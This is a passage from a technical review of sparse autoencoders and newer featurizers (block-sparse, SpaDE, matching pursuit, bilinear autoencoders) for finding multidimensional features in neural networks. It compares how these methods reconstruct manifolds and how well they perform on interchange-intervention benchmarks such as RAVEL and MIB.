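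To measure how well an SAE had captured a manifold, they picked, one at a time, the decoder directions that best explained the manifold's contribution. They then switched off all other latents and checked how much of the contribution the chosen ones could rebuild. If an SAE has captured a circle, about two latents should rebuild nearly all of it.

The SAEs tiled the manifolds when very few latents were active, diluted them when many were, and captured them best at an intermediate number. The latents formed the cleanest groups when between 8 and 16 could fire. The eight manifold types span 2.6 dimensions on average, so four manifolds together need about 10, which falls within that range. But an experimenter who trains an SAE on a language model doesn't know how many dimensions are needed, and the number probably differs from one token to the next.

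The researchers ran the real-model test on the 4,096-dimensional residual stream at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five SAE architectures on 500 million tokens of text: the standard one with a sparsity penalty, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most architectures had sparsity settings of 64, 128 or 256 active latents. The researchers used template sentences to produce the manifolds, which included weekdays (a circle), years (a helix), colours, ages and temperatures.

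No compact group of latents emerged. On average across manifolds and architectures, the share of variance explained kept rising as latents were added, and levelled off only well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold spans. This average doesn't exclude a few good captures. The individual latents behaved like local detectors. On the manifold of years, some fired on a particular last digit and others on a decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the same work, describes a temperature manifold where a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other.

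Dalili and Mahdavi report similar fragmentation at layer 8 of another open model, Mistral-7B, whose activations for the twelve months form a ring. They selected 77 SAE latents that respond to month names, and the 12 most important for representing the months accounted for only 28% of the activity in that set.

These counts are hard to reconcile with the toy SAEs that stopped at two latents per dimension. Real latents may also divide a manifold by context, which a toy manifold lacks. The template sentences could add to the effect because some, such as statements about colour codes, are unusual text. Dorrell found that a GPT-2 SAE trained on English web text met the conditions for an optimal dictionary on similar text but increasingly violated them on code and on French or German.

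### Grouping the latents again

If an SAE scatters a manifold over many latents, one could try to find the group afterwards. The obvious method is to look for latents with similar decoder directions, but this can fail for all three outcomes. Latents that capture a circle may be perpendicular to each other. Latents that tile it point in every direction around the plane, and two on opposite sides have a cosine similarity of $-1$. (Engels and colleagues did find circles by clustering decoder directions, which can work when neighbouring tiles lie close together.)

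Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents fire together. They recorded each latent as on ($s_i=1$) or off ($s_i=-1$) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe interacting magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i b_i\, s_i\Big).$$

$b_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes how latents $i$ and $j$ depend on each other when the states of all the other latents are fixed. If $J_{ij}=0.5$, switching latent $j$ on multiplies the odds that latent $i$ is on by $e^{2}$, or about 7, while $J_{ij}=-0.5$ divides the odds by the same factor. A plain correlation is less specific, because two unrelated latents will be correlated if both tend to fire with a third.

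Positive couplings within a group suggest capture, where the same latents fire all over the manifold. Negative couplings suggest shattering, where different latents fire in separate regions. Dilution gives both signs, because latents for the same region fire together and latents for distant regions do not. The signs are not a perfect guide, so the size of the group matters too. In the four-latent capture of a circle, for example, the latents along $u$ and $-u$ have a negative coupling because they can never fire together.

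The procedure ignores the signs of the couplings when it forms groups, since either sign indicates a relationship. It looks for communities of strongly coupled latents, then checks that the latents' values in each community vary mainly along a few dimensions.

The researchers compared Ising couplings with simpler measures, using the three most important latents for each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature). Ising couplings separated the three sets cleanly, while the similarity of decoder directions and the correlation of activation strengths did not. However, the test involved only nine latents, and the Ising model worked only about as well as a much simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does.

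When they applied the full procedure to a BatchTopK SAE on Llama, it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without those variables being specified in advance. It also found an unexpected group for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They call the method a workaround because latents that respond to several things blur the couplings, and dilution leaves no clean pattern of signs.

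### What tiling costs a large SAE

Tiling also uses up latents that could have represented something else. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a budgeting problem. Suppose feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of activations, and the SAE's loss on it is $L_i(n_i)$ when $n_i$ latents represent it. An SAE with $N$ latents should then minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

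This assumes that each latent represents only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. A feature that is either present or absent needs one latent, and more would be wasted. If all features were like this, the SAE would represent the $N$ most common ones, and every new latent would add a feature.

A manifold can keep absorbing latents. Suppose its loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and features become rarer according to $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best allocation, one more latent reduces the total loss equally wherever it goes, which gives $n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. Let $D$ be the number of features that get at least one latent. Then

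$$D \propto N \;\text{ if } \alpha<\beta, \qquad D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} \;\text{ if } \beta<\alpha .$$

In the second case, using extra latents to tile common manifolds more finely reduces the loss more than using them to represent rare features. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all others were either present or absent, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features when $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$.

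It is unclear whether real SAEs are in this regime. Hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions gave $\beta$ of about 0.05, which is low enough to cause the problem for most plausible values of $\alpha$. But when the distance from the origin varied, the loss levelled off early and the problem disappeared. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, and it is their strongest argument against the worry.

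The paper's estimate of $\alpha$ is poorly supported. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, the latents' firing frequencies followed power laws in rank, with exponents of $-0.74$ and $-0.57$. The paper infers from this that $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. But under its own formula the exponent equals $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and the SAEs would be in the harmless regime. The frequencies of latents may also differ from those of features, especially if the SAE tiles.

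Heavy tiling would require many decoder directions to crowd together, which can be checked more directly. Gemma Scope SAEs showed little crowding. Some had between 10 and 100 latents with a near-duplicate (cosine similarity above 0.97), but in the one SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, the duplicates never fired. SAEs trained on the image classifier Inception-v1 had many more close neighbours, which might be tiles or redundant copies. The language-model evidence so far suggests that a manifold takes up tens of latents when a few would do, which is wasteful but far from the simulation's worst case.

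### Fragmented geometry and the question of use

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun propose encoders built from whole subspaces. They argue that ordinary SAEs fragment a manifold's geometry rather than lose it. The Llama results support this. Projecting activations onto the span of the decoder directions of just three latents recovered the arrangement of the weekdays and of the colours. Different SAEs learned quite different directions, but their activity patterns on inputs from a single manifold were closely aligned.

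The clearest example comes from a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Ten of these together cover the character count. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, the next between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widen at higher counts. Because the ranges overlap, two or three of the ten latents are active at a time. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of its variation. The researchers could reconstruct the curve closely from the ten latents alone, with slight kinks near the decoder directions.

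The pieces still make the network harder to understand, because an explanation in terms of latents has to describe each piece and all the interactions between them. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". They could avoid it here because they knew which quantity to plot. For an unfamiliar concept, nobody knows in advance what the coordinates should be.

Intact geometry is also not evidence that the network uses the variable. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, and the Ising model is fitted to which latents fire together on text, so neither uses the network's output. A strong coupling may only reflect which topics occur together, as with the months that formed a ring in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder even though each was a separate yes-or-no feature.

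The interventions in these studies acted on subspaces, not on latents. Bhalla and colleagues shifted Llama's activations along each manifold's main directions of variation and tracked the probabilities of words such as "freezing" and "burning". In a 42-character line, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another. Making this replacement within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Removing the subspace raised the model's loss substantially only where the next token was a line break.

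These results are good evidence that Haiku uses the character count, but they don't depend on the crosscoder. An interchange intervention on the latents would be a harder test, and dilution makes it harder still because the intervention would have to swap many latents. A ring of months fits in a plane, while 77 decoder directions can span up to 77 dimensions, so swapping all 77 latents could transfer much more than the month.

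## Which sparse encoders are built for multidimensional or nonlinear variables?

To prevent the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues described, researchers have changed the SAE's rule for picking active latents, its grouping of latents, or its decoder. Most of the new designs still represent each concept in a flat subspace. They can find the subspace that holds a variable, but the experimenter still has to work out which coordinates within it the network uses.

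### New rules for picking latents

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE assumes a geometry for the concepts it can find. A latent can represent a single concept only if it fires in the region of activation space that the concept occupies, and the encoder limits the shape of the region where a latent can fire. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can single out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent fires when its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest, which works if concepts differ in direction. Because $k$ is the same for every input, a TopK SAE also assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

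Their own encoder, SpaDE (short for "sparsemax distance encoder"), drops these assumptions. Each latent has a prototype $p_i$, which is a point in activation space, and the code depends on the distances to these points:

$$f = \text{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\lVert h-p_1\rVert^2,\;\dots,\;-\lambda\lVert h-p_m\rVert^2\big).$$

Sparsemax returns the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is closest to its input, so nearby prototypes share the total and distant ones get exactly zero. Suppose two concepts lie on the same ray, one at distance 1 from the origin and the other at distance 3. With a prototype at each point and $\lambda = 1/4$, the code is $(1, 0)$ at distance 1, $(0.5, 0.5)$ at distance 2 and $(0, 1)$ at distance 3. SpaDE can therefore distinguish concepts by magnitude as well as direction.

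Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in a plane, including some clusters that no straight line could separate from the rest. On one of these, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had F1 scores of at most 0.5, while SpaDE's best latent scored 1. In a second test, the clusters had 6 to 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, while SpaDE activated more latents for higher-dimensional clusters.

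SpaDE's decoder is still linear, and because the code adds up to 1, the output is a weighted average of fixed vectors. This suits concepts that exclude one another, which are the only kind the paper studies. If one concept alone gives the activation $(3,0)$, another alone gives $(0,4)$, and both together give $(3,4)$, then no weighted average of the first two activations equals the third.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder in a way that does allow sums. Their MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time. It starts with the remainder $r = h$ (after subtracting a bias) and repeats three operations:

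$$j = \arg\max_i\; d_i\cdot r, \qquad f_j \leftarrow f_j + d_j\cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_j\cdot r)\,d_j .$$

Suppose two decoder directions overlap, with $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $3d_1$ has a dot product of 1.8 with $d_2$, which is more than the 1 that the activation $d_2$ would give. No threshold on this dot product can accept the real signal and reject the false one. Matching pursuit assigns 3 to $d_1$, which leaves nothing for $d_2$. An ordinary SAE can use separate encoder weights to correct some of these overlaps, but can't correct them all when there are more directions than dimensions.

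After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used. This suits hierarchies in which a specific concept's direction is perpendicular to its parent's, while concepts at the same level may overlap. On artificial data with such a hierarchy, the MP-SAE recovered both relationships, but existing SAEs did not.

Each step is linear in $r$, but $r$ depends on the earlier choices, so the code as a whole is a nonlinear function of $h$. This process resembles how small GRUs remove symbols one at a time from an onion code, which Costa and colleagues cite as a motivation. But matching pursuit removes everything along a direction at once. In the two-symbol example with $\gamma = 0.4$, the network stores "a a" as $1.4\,a$, and matching pursuit turns this into a single latent with the value 1.4, leaving no latent for the second symbol.

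### Blocks of latents

The block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) of Fel and colleagues limit the number of active manifolds, but not the number of coordinates used to locate the activation on each one. They divide the latents into $G$ blocks of $b$ latents each and rebuild the activation as

$$\hat h = \sum_{g\,\in\,\text{active}} D_g\, f_g .$$

$D_g$ contains the $b$ decoder directions of block $g$, and $f_g$ contains its $b$ coordinates. The encoder computes the coordinates of every block, keeps the $k$ blocks with the greatest length $\lVert f_g\rVert$, and sets the others to zero. If one block has coordinates $(0.6, 0.8)$ and another has $(0.9, 0)$, their lengths are 1 and 0.9. With $k=1$, the encoder keeps the first block, even though the second has the largest single coordinate. All coordinates in an active block can be nonzero, because $k$ limits only the number of active blocks.

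The method selects subspaces using the length of a point within each one because, unlike the point's coordinates, this length is the same for any choice of perpendicular axes. The selection therefore favours no direction inside a subspace.

Fel and colleagues also derive this rule from a probability model. Each block is active with probability $\pi$, and its coordinates are then spread evenly over a ball of radius $R$. If the activation also contains Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable code minimizes

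$$\tfrac12\Big\lVert h - \sum_g D_g f_g\Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\cdot(\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\log\!\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(R)\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{vol}(R)$ is the volume of the ball. Finding the exact minimum takes too long in general, so they propose three approximations:

- The vanilla BSF computes $f = Wh + c$ with freely learned weights and keeps the $k$ longest blocks.
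- The Grassmannian BSF requires the directions within each block to be perpendicular unit vectors. It reuses them in the encoder, $f_g = \gamma D_g^\top h$, with one learned scale $\gamma$ for all blocks.
- The Group Lasso BSF multiplies each block by $\max(1-\theta_g/\lVert f_g\rVert,\,0)$, which shrinks every block and turns off those shorter than a learned threshold $\theta_g$. Its loss includes a penalty on the total length of the blocks, so the number of active blocks can vary.

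None of these encoders uses a ReLU, because non-negative coordinates would restrict a block to part of its subspace. With two perpendicular directions, non-negative coordinates cover only a quarter of the plane. A point on the unit circle at $135^\circ$ has the coordinates $(-0.71, 0.71)$, and a ReLU would turn these into $(0, 0.71)$, a shorter vector at $90^\circ$.

In all three variants, each block's contribution lies in a flat subspace. A two-dimensional block can still help with the polar code, because the length of $f_g$ is then $r$ and its direction gives $\theta$. But the experimenter has to choose these polar coordinates after training. Fel and colleagues use a block's length to measure how strongly a concept is present, and describe how the concept varies using the main directions in which the block's output varies.

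Dalili and Mahdavi propose a similar design for language models, called SASA. It keeps the $s$ strongest groups of latents and penalizes each group's nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), so that a group can drop unneeded dimensions. They prove that, in an idealized case with one feature, the best solution uses a single group that recovers the feature's whole subspace. On GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, SASA reduced absorption, a fault in which a general latent fails to activate when it should because a more specific latent activates instead.

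### Planted manifolds

Fel and colleagues tested recovery on artificial activations with 128 dimensions, built from 128 known factors. Half of the factors were line segments, and the rest were curved or flat shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of four factors, without noise. For each factor, they found the block whose activity best predicted that factor's presence, then measured how much of the factor's contribution the block could rebuild alone.

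| Method | Average $R^2$ per factor |
|---|---|
| Least-squares fit with the true subspaces given | 0.99 |
| The three BSFs | 0.93–0.97 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| MFA | 0.38 |

The comparison let the TopK SAE combine as many of its best-fitting latents as the factor had dimensions, so its low score isn't due to counting only one latent.

SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026 for language models, also groups latents, but its encoder has a hidden layer. That layer applies a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The encoder then reduces each group to a few coordinates and selects groups by the length of their coordinate vectors, compared across a whole batch of activations. The extra nonlinearity made recovery worse, since the score rose to 0.85 when Fel and colleagues removed the leaky ReLU and selected groups separately for each activation.

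MFA, the mixture of factor analyzers used in *From Directions to Regions*, makes a different assumption about the activations. It first draws one region $c$, then a point inside it:

$$h = \mu_c + W_c\, z + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_c$ are its local directions, $z$ gives the position along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that is independent in each dimension. When several regions could explain an activation, MFA averages their reconstructions, weighted by each region's probability. The weights reflect uncertainty about which region produced the activation, so MFA has the same trouble with sums as SpaDE. Giving every combination of four factors its own region would take about 10.7 million regions. Fel and colleagues raised MFA's score to 0.88 by adding contributions from its learned subspaces instead of averaging them, though they call this a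 heuristic because it no longer follows MFA's model.

The test favours BSFs because the artificial activations follow the model that BSFs assume. The results also show each method at its best settings, and the vanilla BSF did best with four active blocks, the true number of factors, which nobody knows in a real network. MFA could still work for language models despite its low score, because it did well on the interchange tests in *MIB* and real activations may sometimes fall into separate regions.

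### How many dimensions does a concept need?

On real activations, larger blocks always improve reconstruction, so reconstruction error can't reveal the right block size. Fel and colleagues instead counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy:

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(\text{coordinates}) + L(\text{remaining error}) + \tfrac1N L(\text{dictionary}).$$

The first term identifies the active blocks, and the last spreads the bits needed to describe the dictionary over $N$ activations. Grouping latents into blocks can make the first term much smaller. With three latents per block, choosing 16 of 4,096 blocks takes about 148 bits, while choosing the same number of latents individually, 48 of 12,288, takes about 449.

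The accuracy requirement came from adding increasing amounts of rounding error to the final-layer activations of DINOv3, an image model. Classification and segmentation barely suffered until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9. At an $R^2$ of 0.8, the Grassmannian BSF gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, and it did better than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested. These comparisons hold $G$ and $k$ fixed, so a code with $b$-dimensional blocks has $b$ times as many directions as a single-direction code, though the description length accounts for the extra directions.

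The result is weaker for the vanilla BSF. Its best block size ranged from one to three, so single directions did best at some settings. Fel and colleagues warn that the minima are shallow and that only the general trend is reliable.

They also measured how many of its available dimensions each block used. The stable rank is

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2},$$

where $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of the covariance of the block's coordinates. It equals 1 if all the variation is along one direction and $b$ if the variation is equal in every direction. The average levelled off near 3 even when blocks had 16 dimensions, and Fel and colleagues report that blocks rarely exceeded 4. They conclude that most concepts in DINOv3 have two to four dimensions.

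That conclusion depends on the measure. Stable rank gives little weight to minor directions, while effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the spectrum, gives them more. Effective rank was roughly 10 out of 16 for the vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs and below 3 for the Group Lasso BSF. The evidence therefore supports a few dominant dimensions per block, but not a firm upper limit. Both measures also count the dimensions of the flat space, not of the manifold inside it. Fel and colleagues expect the right design to differ between language and video.

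### The curves in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. Earlier work with SAEs had found latents that filled the gaps between these neurons, but each latent still covered only a narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional Grassmannian block that stayed active at every orientation. As they rotated a synthetic curve through $360^\circ$, the block's output traced a closed loop, which they split into Fourier harmonics:

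$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega\ge1}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta + c_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big).$$

The first harmonic, which completes one cycle per rotation, accounted for 59% of the variance, the second for 18%, and the third for 12%. The second repeats every $180^\circ$, which could explain why some known curve neurons respond equally to a curve and the same curve rotated by $180^\circ$.

Any closed loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, so Fel and colleagues checked whether noise or the featurizer could have produced the higher ones. They kept only the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, and ran the result through the same trained block. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance, so the higher harmonics must come from the network's activations.

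This still doesn't show that InceptionV1 uses the harmonics as separate variables. Many loops that aren't perfect circles have higher harmonics, including one traced by a population of neurons that each respond to a narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues did not intervene on the curve block to see which harmonics later layers use.

The researchers intervened in SDXL, an image generator, by setting a "pretzel" block to different values taken from real activations while the model drew a pretzel. This changed the pretzel's shape. Neighbouring settings on a grid fitted to the block's activations gave similar images, but the grid's axes had no clear meaning. The experiment shows that the block affects the image but doesn't identify separate variables within the block.

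### Quadratic latents and nonlinear decoders

Bilinear autoencoders replace the weighted sum in each latent with a quadratic function. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, introduced them as a way to find manifolds from the autoencoder's weights alone. One of their examples is an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. The latents and the reconstruction are

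$$f_i = h^\top W_i\, h, \qquad h h^\top \approx \sum_i f_i\, W_i .$$

Each $W_i$ is a symmetric matrix, and $hh^\top$ is the table of all products of two entries of $h$. This table has $d^2$ entries, but training does not need to build it, because the error simplifies to

$$\Big\lVert hh^\top - \sum_i f_i W_i\Big\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^4 - 2\sum_i f_i^2 + \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\,\langle W_i, W_j\rangle ,$$

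where $\langle W_i, W_j\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

On the polar plane, a quadratic latent can measure the radius $r$ regardless of the angle, which a linear latent can't. If $W$ is the identity matrix, the latent equals $x^2+y^2 = r^2$. The angle is harder to measure because the other quadratic functions of the plane are combinations of $r^2\cos2\theta$ and $r^2\sin2\theta$, which depend on both $r$ and $\theta$ and can't distinguish opposite points. If $S$ from the digit task lay on a circle centred on the origin, these latents would give the same values for 1 and 6. Products with another part of the activation could distinguish them.

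It is also unclear how to swap one of these latents. The base $(2,0)$ gives

$$hh^\top = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = 2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The source $(0,1)$ has $r^2 = 1$, so swapping only $r^2$ changes the first coefficient from 2 to 0.5. The resulting matrix has 2.5 and $-1.5$ on its diagonal. An activation's diagonal entries are the squares of its coordinates and can't be negative, so this matrix doesn't correspond to any $h$. An interchange intervention would need an extra rule to turn it into an activation.

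*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compares three restrictions on $W_i$. "Atomic" latents square a single projection, $f_i = (w_i\cdot h)^2$. "Composite" latents combine a few such squares, and "quadratic" latents combine them freely. Across the even-numbered layers of Qwen 3.5 (0.8 billion parameters), quadratic latents reconstructed best and atomic latents worst. At layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite latents well, while quadratic latents nearly always used many more.

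A two-dimensional composite latent can cover a circle, but its value may be the same at every point, in which case it detects the concept but not the activation's position on the circle. To see that position, Dooms and colleagues project the activations onto the eigenvectors of $W_i$, which span a flat subspace. Their interactive plots show smooth variation and separate clusters, but the researchers leave causal tests to future work.

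Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, keeps an ordinary TopK encoder and adds products of latents to the decoder. In simplified form, the reconstruction is

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,(d_i + w_i) + q\Big(\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\; v_i\odot v_j\Big),$$

where $w_i$ and $v_i$ are additional learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $q$ is a small network. Such a decoder could write $r\cos\theta$ from separate latents for $r$ and $\cos\theta$. But each latent still comes from a weighted sum followed by a selection step, which can't extract either of them from the polar plane.

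On OpenLLaMA-3B, the combined model reduced reconstruction error by 41% compared with an SAE. Most of the benefit came from the added linear terms, which alone reduced the distortion of the language model's predictions by 50.9%, compared with 51.9% when the products were included. Claflin also fixed one feature derived from the products at several values and measured the effect on formal and emotional words. The effects of formality and emotion were not additive ($p = 0.027$), and a control feature showed no such pattern. However, Claflin had selected the main feature from 7,500 candidates because it responded strongly to the same two properties.

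*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using hidden layers in both the encoder and the decoder. It combines an SAE with a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution. Lu, Zhu and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers certain data spread over a union of manifolds, and they report sparser codes than comparable SAEs on images and language model activations. In a union, each point lies on one manifold, so the proof does not cover data formed by adding points from several manifolds. A deep decoder has no fixed subspace for each latent, because the effect of changing one latent can depend on all the others.

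| Design | Form of the output | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SpaDE | Average of fixed vectors | Detecting parts of speech in small transformers and object classes in DINOv2 |
| MP-SAE | Sum of fixed directions | A planted hierarchy; features in the image models CLIP and DINOv2 |
| SASA | Sum of points in flat subspaces | Less absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B |
| BSF | Sum of points in flat subspaces | Planted manifolds, InceptionV1, DINOv3; steering SDXL |
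| SMixAE | Sum of points in flat subspaces | Planted manifolds, in the comparison by Fel and colleagues |
| MFA | Average of points in flat, offset regions | Interchange interventions on language models |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Sum of matrices that approximates $hh^\top$ | Reconstruction and plots for Qwen 3.5 |
| Decoder with products | Fixed directions plus a nonlinear term | Reconstruction and fixed feature values in OpenLLaMA-3B |
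| Deep encoder and decoder | Any shape the decoder can learn | Artificial data, images and language model activations |

### Can the encoder invent the structure?

Most sparse encoders have less opportunity to compute the variable themselves than an unrestricted alignment map does, because they aren't trained on the algorithm's answers. They can still impose a shape that isn't in the data. In one test by Hindupur and colleagues, SpaDE split a single planted cluster into two.

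Planted data offer a partial answer because the true structure is known. The high scores of BSFs show that they can recover manifolds that exist, but the scores are less informative about whether BSFs also produce spurious ones. The vanilla BSF's best setting had 256 blocks for 128 factors, so at least half of the blocks matched no factor, and the score did not count these unmatched blocks.

The scores also don't measure whether a method finds the right variables within a block. A block can reconstruct a planted disc perfectly with horizontal and vertical coordinates, even though the disc was generated from $r$ and $\theta$.

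The noise test on InceptionV1 checks more directly whether the trained featurizer invents structure, because it uses an input that lacks the claimed structure. Retraining is another check. Dooms and colleagues trained bilinear autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. When the penalties were similar, the structure captured by the whole dictionary agreed by more than 90%, but individual latents agreed by only 15–50%. A single latent may therefore reflect the autoencoder's settings as much as the language model.

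## Do the features of sparse encoders pass interchange tests?

Most of the evidence for sparse encoders comes from reconstruction scores, plots and planted data, which can't show that a network uses the variables the encoders find. Swapping latents between two inputs tests this directly. In benchmarks that use this test, SAE latents have mostly scored no better than raw neurons and clearly worse than the subspaces DAS learns.

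### How to swap latents

The test combines an SAE with an ordinary interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, record both activations at the chosen site, and encode each one.
2. Build a mixed code $\tilde f$ that takes the latents in a set $\Pi$ from the source and all others from the base.
3. Decode the mixed code and add back the part of the base activation that the SAE failed to rebuild:

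$$h_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i \tilde f_i\, d_i + \big(h_{\text{base}} - \hat h_{\text{base}}\big).$$

4. Let the rest of the network run and score its output with IIA as usual.

The error term in step 3 makes $h_{\text{new}}$ equal $h_{\text{base}}$ when $\Pi$ is empty. Without it, the SAE's reconstruction error would change the network's behaviour on every run. But the error always comes from the base, and it may contain part of the variable.

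Suppose the ten values of the running sum $S$ are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE reconstructs each point with the right direction but only 60% of its length. The base has $S=0$, at $(1,0)$, and the source has $S=3$, at $108^\circ$. Replacing all the base's latents for $S$ with the source's keeps the base's reconstruction error, $(0.4, 0)$, and adds 60% of the source's vector. The result is $(0.21, 0.57)$, which lies at $69^\circ$, closest to the position for $S=2$. A network that computes $S$ from the angle would therefore give the wrong answer, even though the latents distinguish all ten sums perfectly.

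The set $\Pi$ usually comes from a learned mask $m$, which gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1, as Boundless DAS does for rotated coordinates. During training, the mixed code is $(1-m)\odot f_{\text{base}} + m\odot f_{\text{source}}$, and gradient descent adjusts the mask to make the network's outputs match those the algorithm predicts. So although the SAE learns its dictionary without supervision, the choice of latents depends on the algorithm's outputs.

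One could instead pick the latents that best correlate with the variable. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) warns that a latent with a stronger score of this kind may not have a larger effect under intervention. Part of the gap between score and effect is an omitted-variable term, which arises when a latent's score includes the effects of other latents that fire alongside it.

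Selecting latents is harder when the SAE has tiled a variable. If ten latents each stand for one value of $S$ and the mask misses one of them, the swap goes wrong whenever exactly one of the two inputs has that value, which happens in 18% of random pairs. If the base has it, that value stays in place next to the source's, and if the source has it, the swap removes the base's value without replacing it.

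With a block-sparse featurizer, the mask needs only one entry per block, and a swap moves all of a block's coordinates together:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \sum_{g\in\Pi} D_g\big(f_g(h_{\text{source}}) - f_g(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

Interchanging a whole block avoids half-selected circles, but it also transfers everything else in the block. To change only the angle in a polar code, the experimenter would still have to switch to polar coordinates within the block. The "pretzel" experiment on SDXL came close to a block interchange, because it used block values from real activations. But no algorithm predicted what the new image should look like, so there was no IIA to compute.

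### Cause and isolation in RAVEL

*RAVEL* (2024) introduced a benchmark for methods that separate the attributes of an entity, such as a city's country, continent and language. A method's cause score measures how often a swap changes the target attribute to the source's value, and its isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The "disentangle" score is the average of the two.

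*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, applies interchange tests to latents. In its example, the experimenter encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", then uses a learned mask to replace some of Paris's latents with Tokyo's. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.

The average can be misleading, as RAVEL's results for verbs show.

| Attribute of the verb | SAE: cause | SAE: isolation | Principal components: cause | Principal components: isolation |
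|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 3.5 | 93.4 | 59.5 | 4.9 |
| Past tense | 87.3 | 15.4 | 95.3 | 4.6 |
| Pronunciation | 3.0 | 85.4 | 66.5 | 2.1 |
| Singular form | 82.3 | 14.3 | 93.3 | 4.2 |

The SAE didn't separate any of the four attributes. For two of them, swapping its features changed almost nothing, and for the other two it changed nearly everything. Either failure gives a disentangle score near 50, so the SAE's 48.1 isn't evidence that it separates attributes better than principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), which score 41.3.

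Reducing feature splitting and absorption may not help SAEs pass interchange tests. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty that reduces both in BatchTopK SAEs, but their RAVEL scores were about the same as without the penalty.

### The MIB benchmark

The causal variable track of the MIB benchmark compares methods on five kinds of task: multiple-choice questions about the colour of objects, school science questions (ARC), two-digit addition, the city part of RAVEL, and indirect object identification. The models are Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and GPT-2 small. Experimenters keep only examples that the model answers correctly. The SAEs come from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so only Gemma and Llama have SAE scores.

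For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the right choice and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base labels its choices A to D and the third is right, while in the source the first choice is right and its letter is Q. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer A, the letter of the base's first choice, and swapping in the source's letter should make it answer Q.

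The table gives IIA for Llama as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Neurons, principal components and SAE latents all use learned masks.

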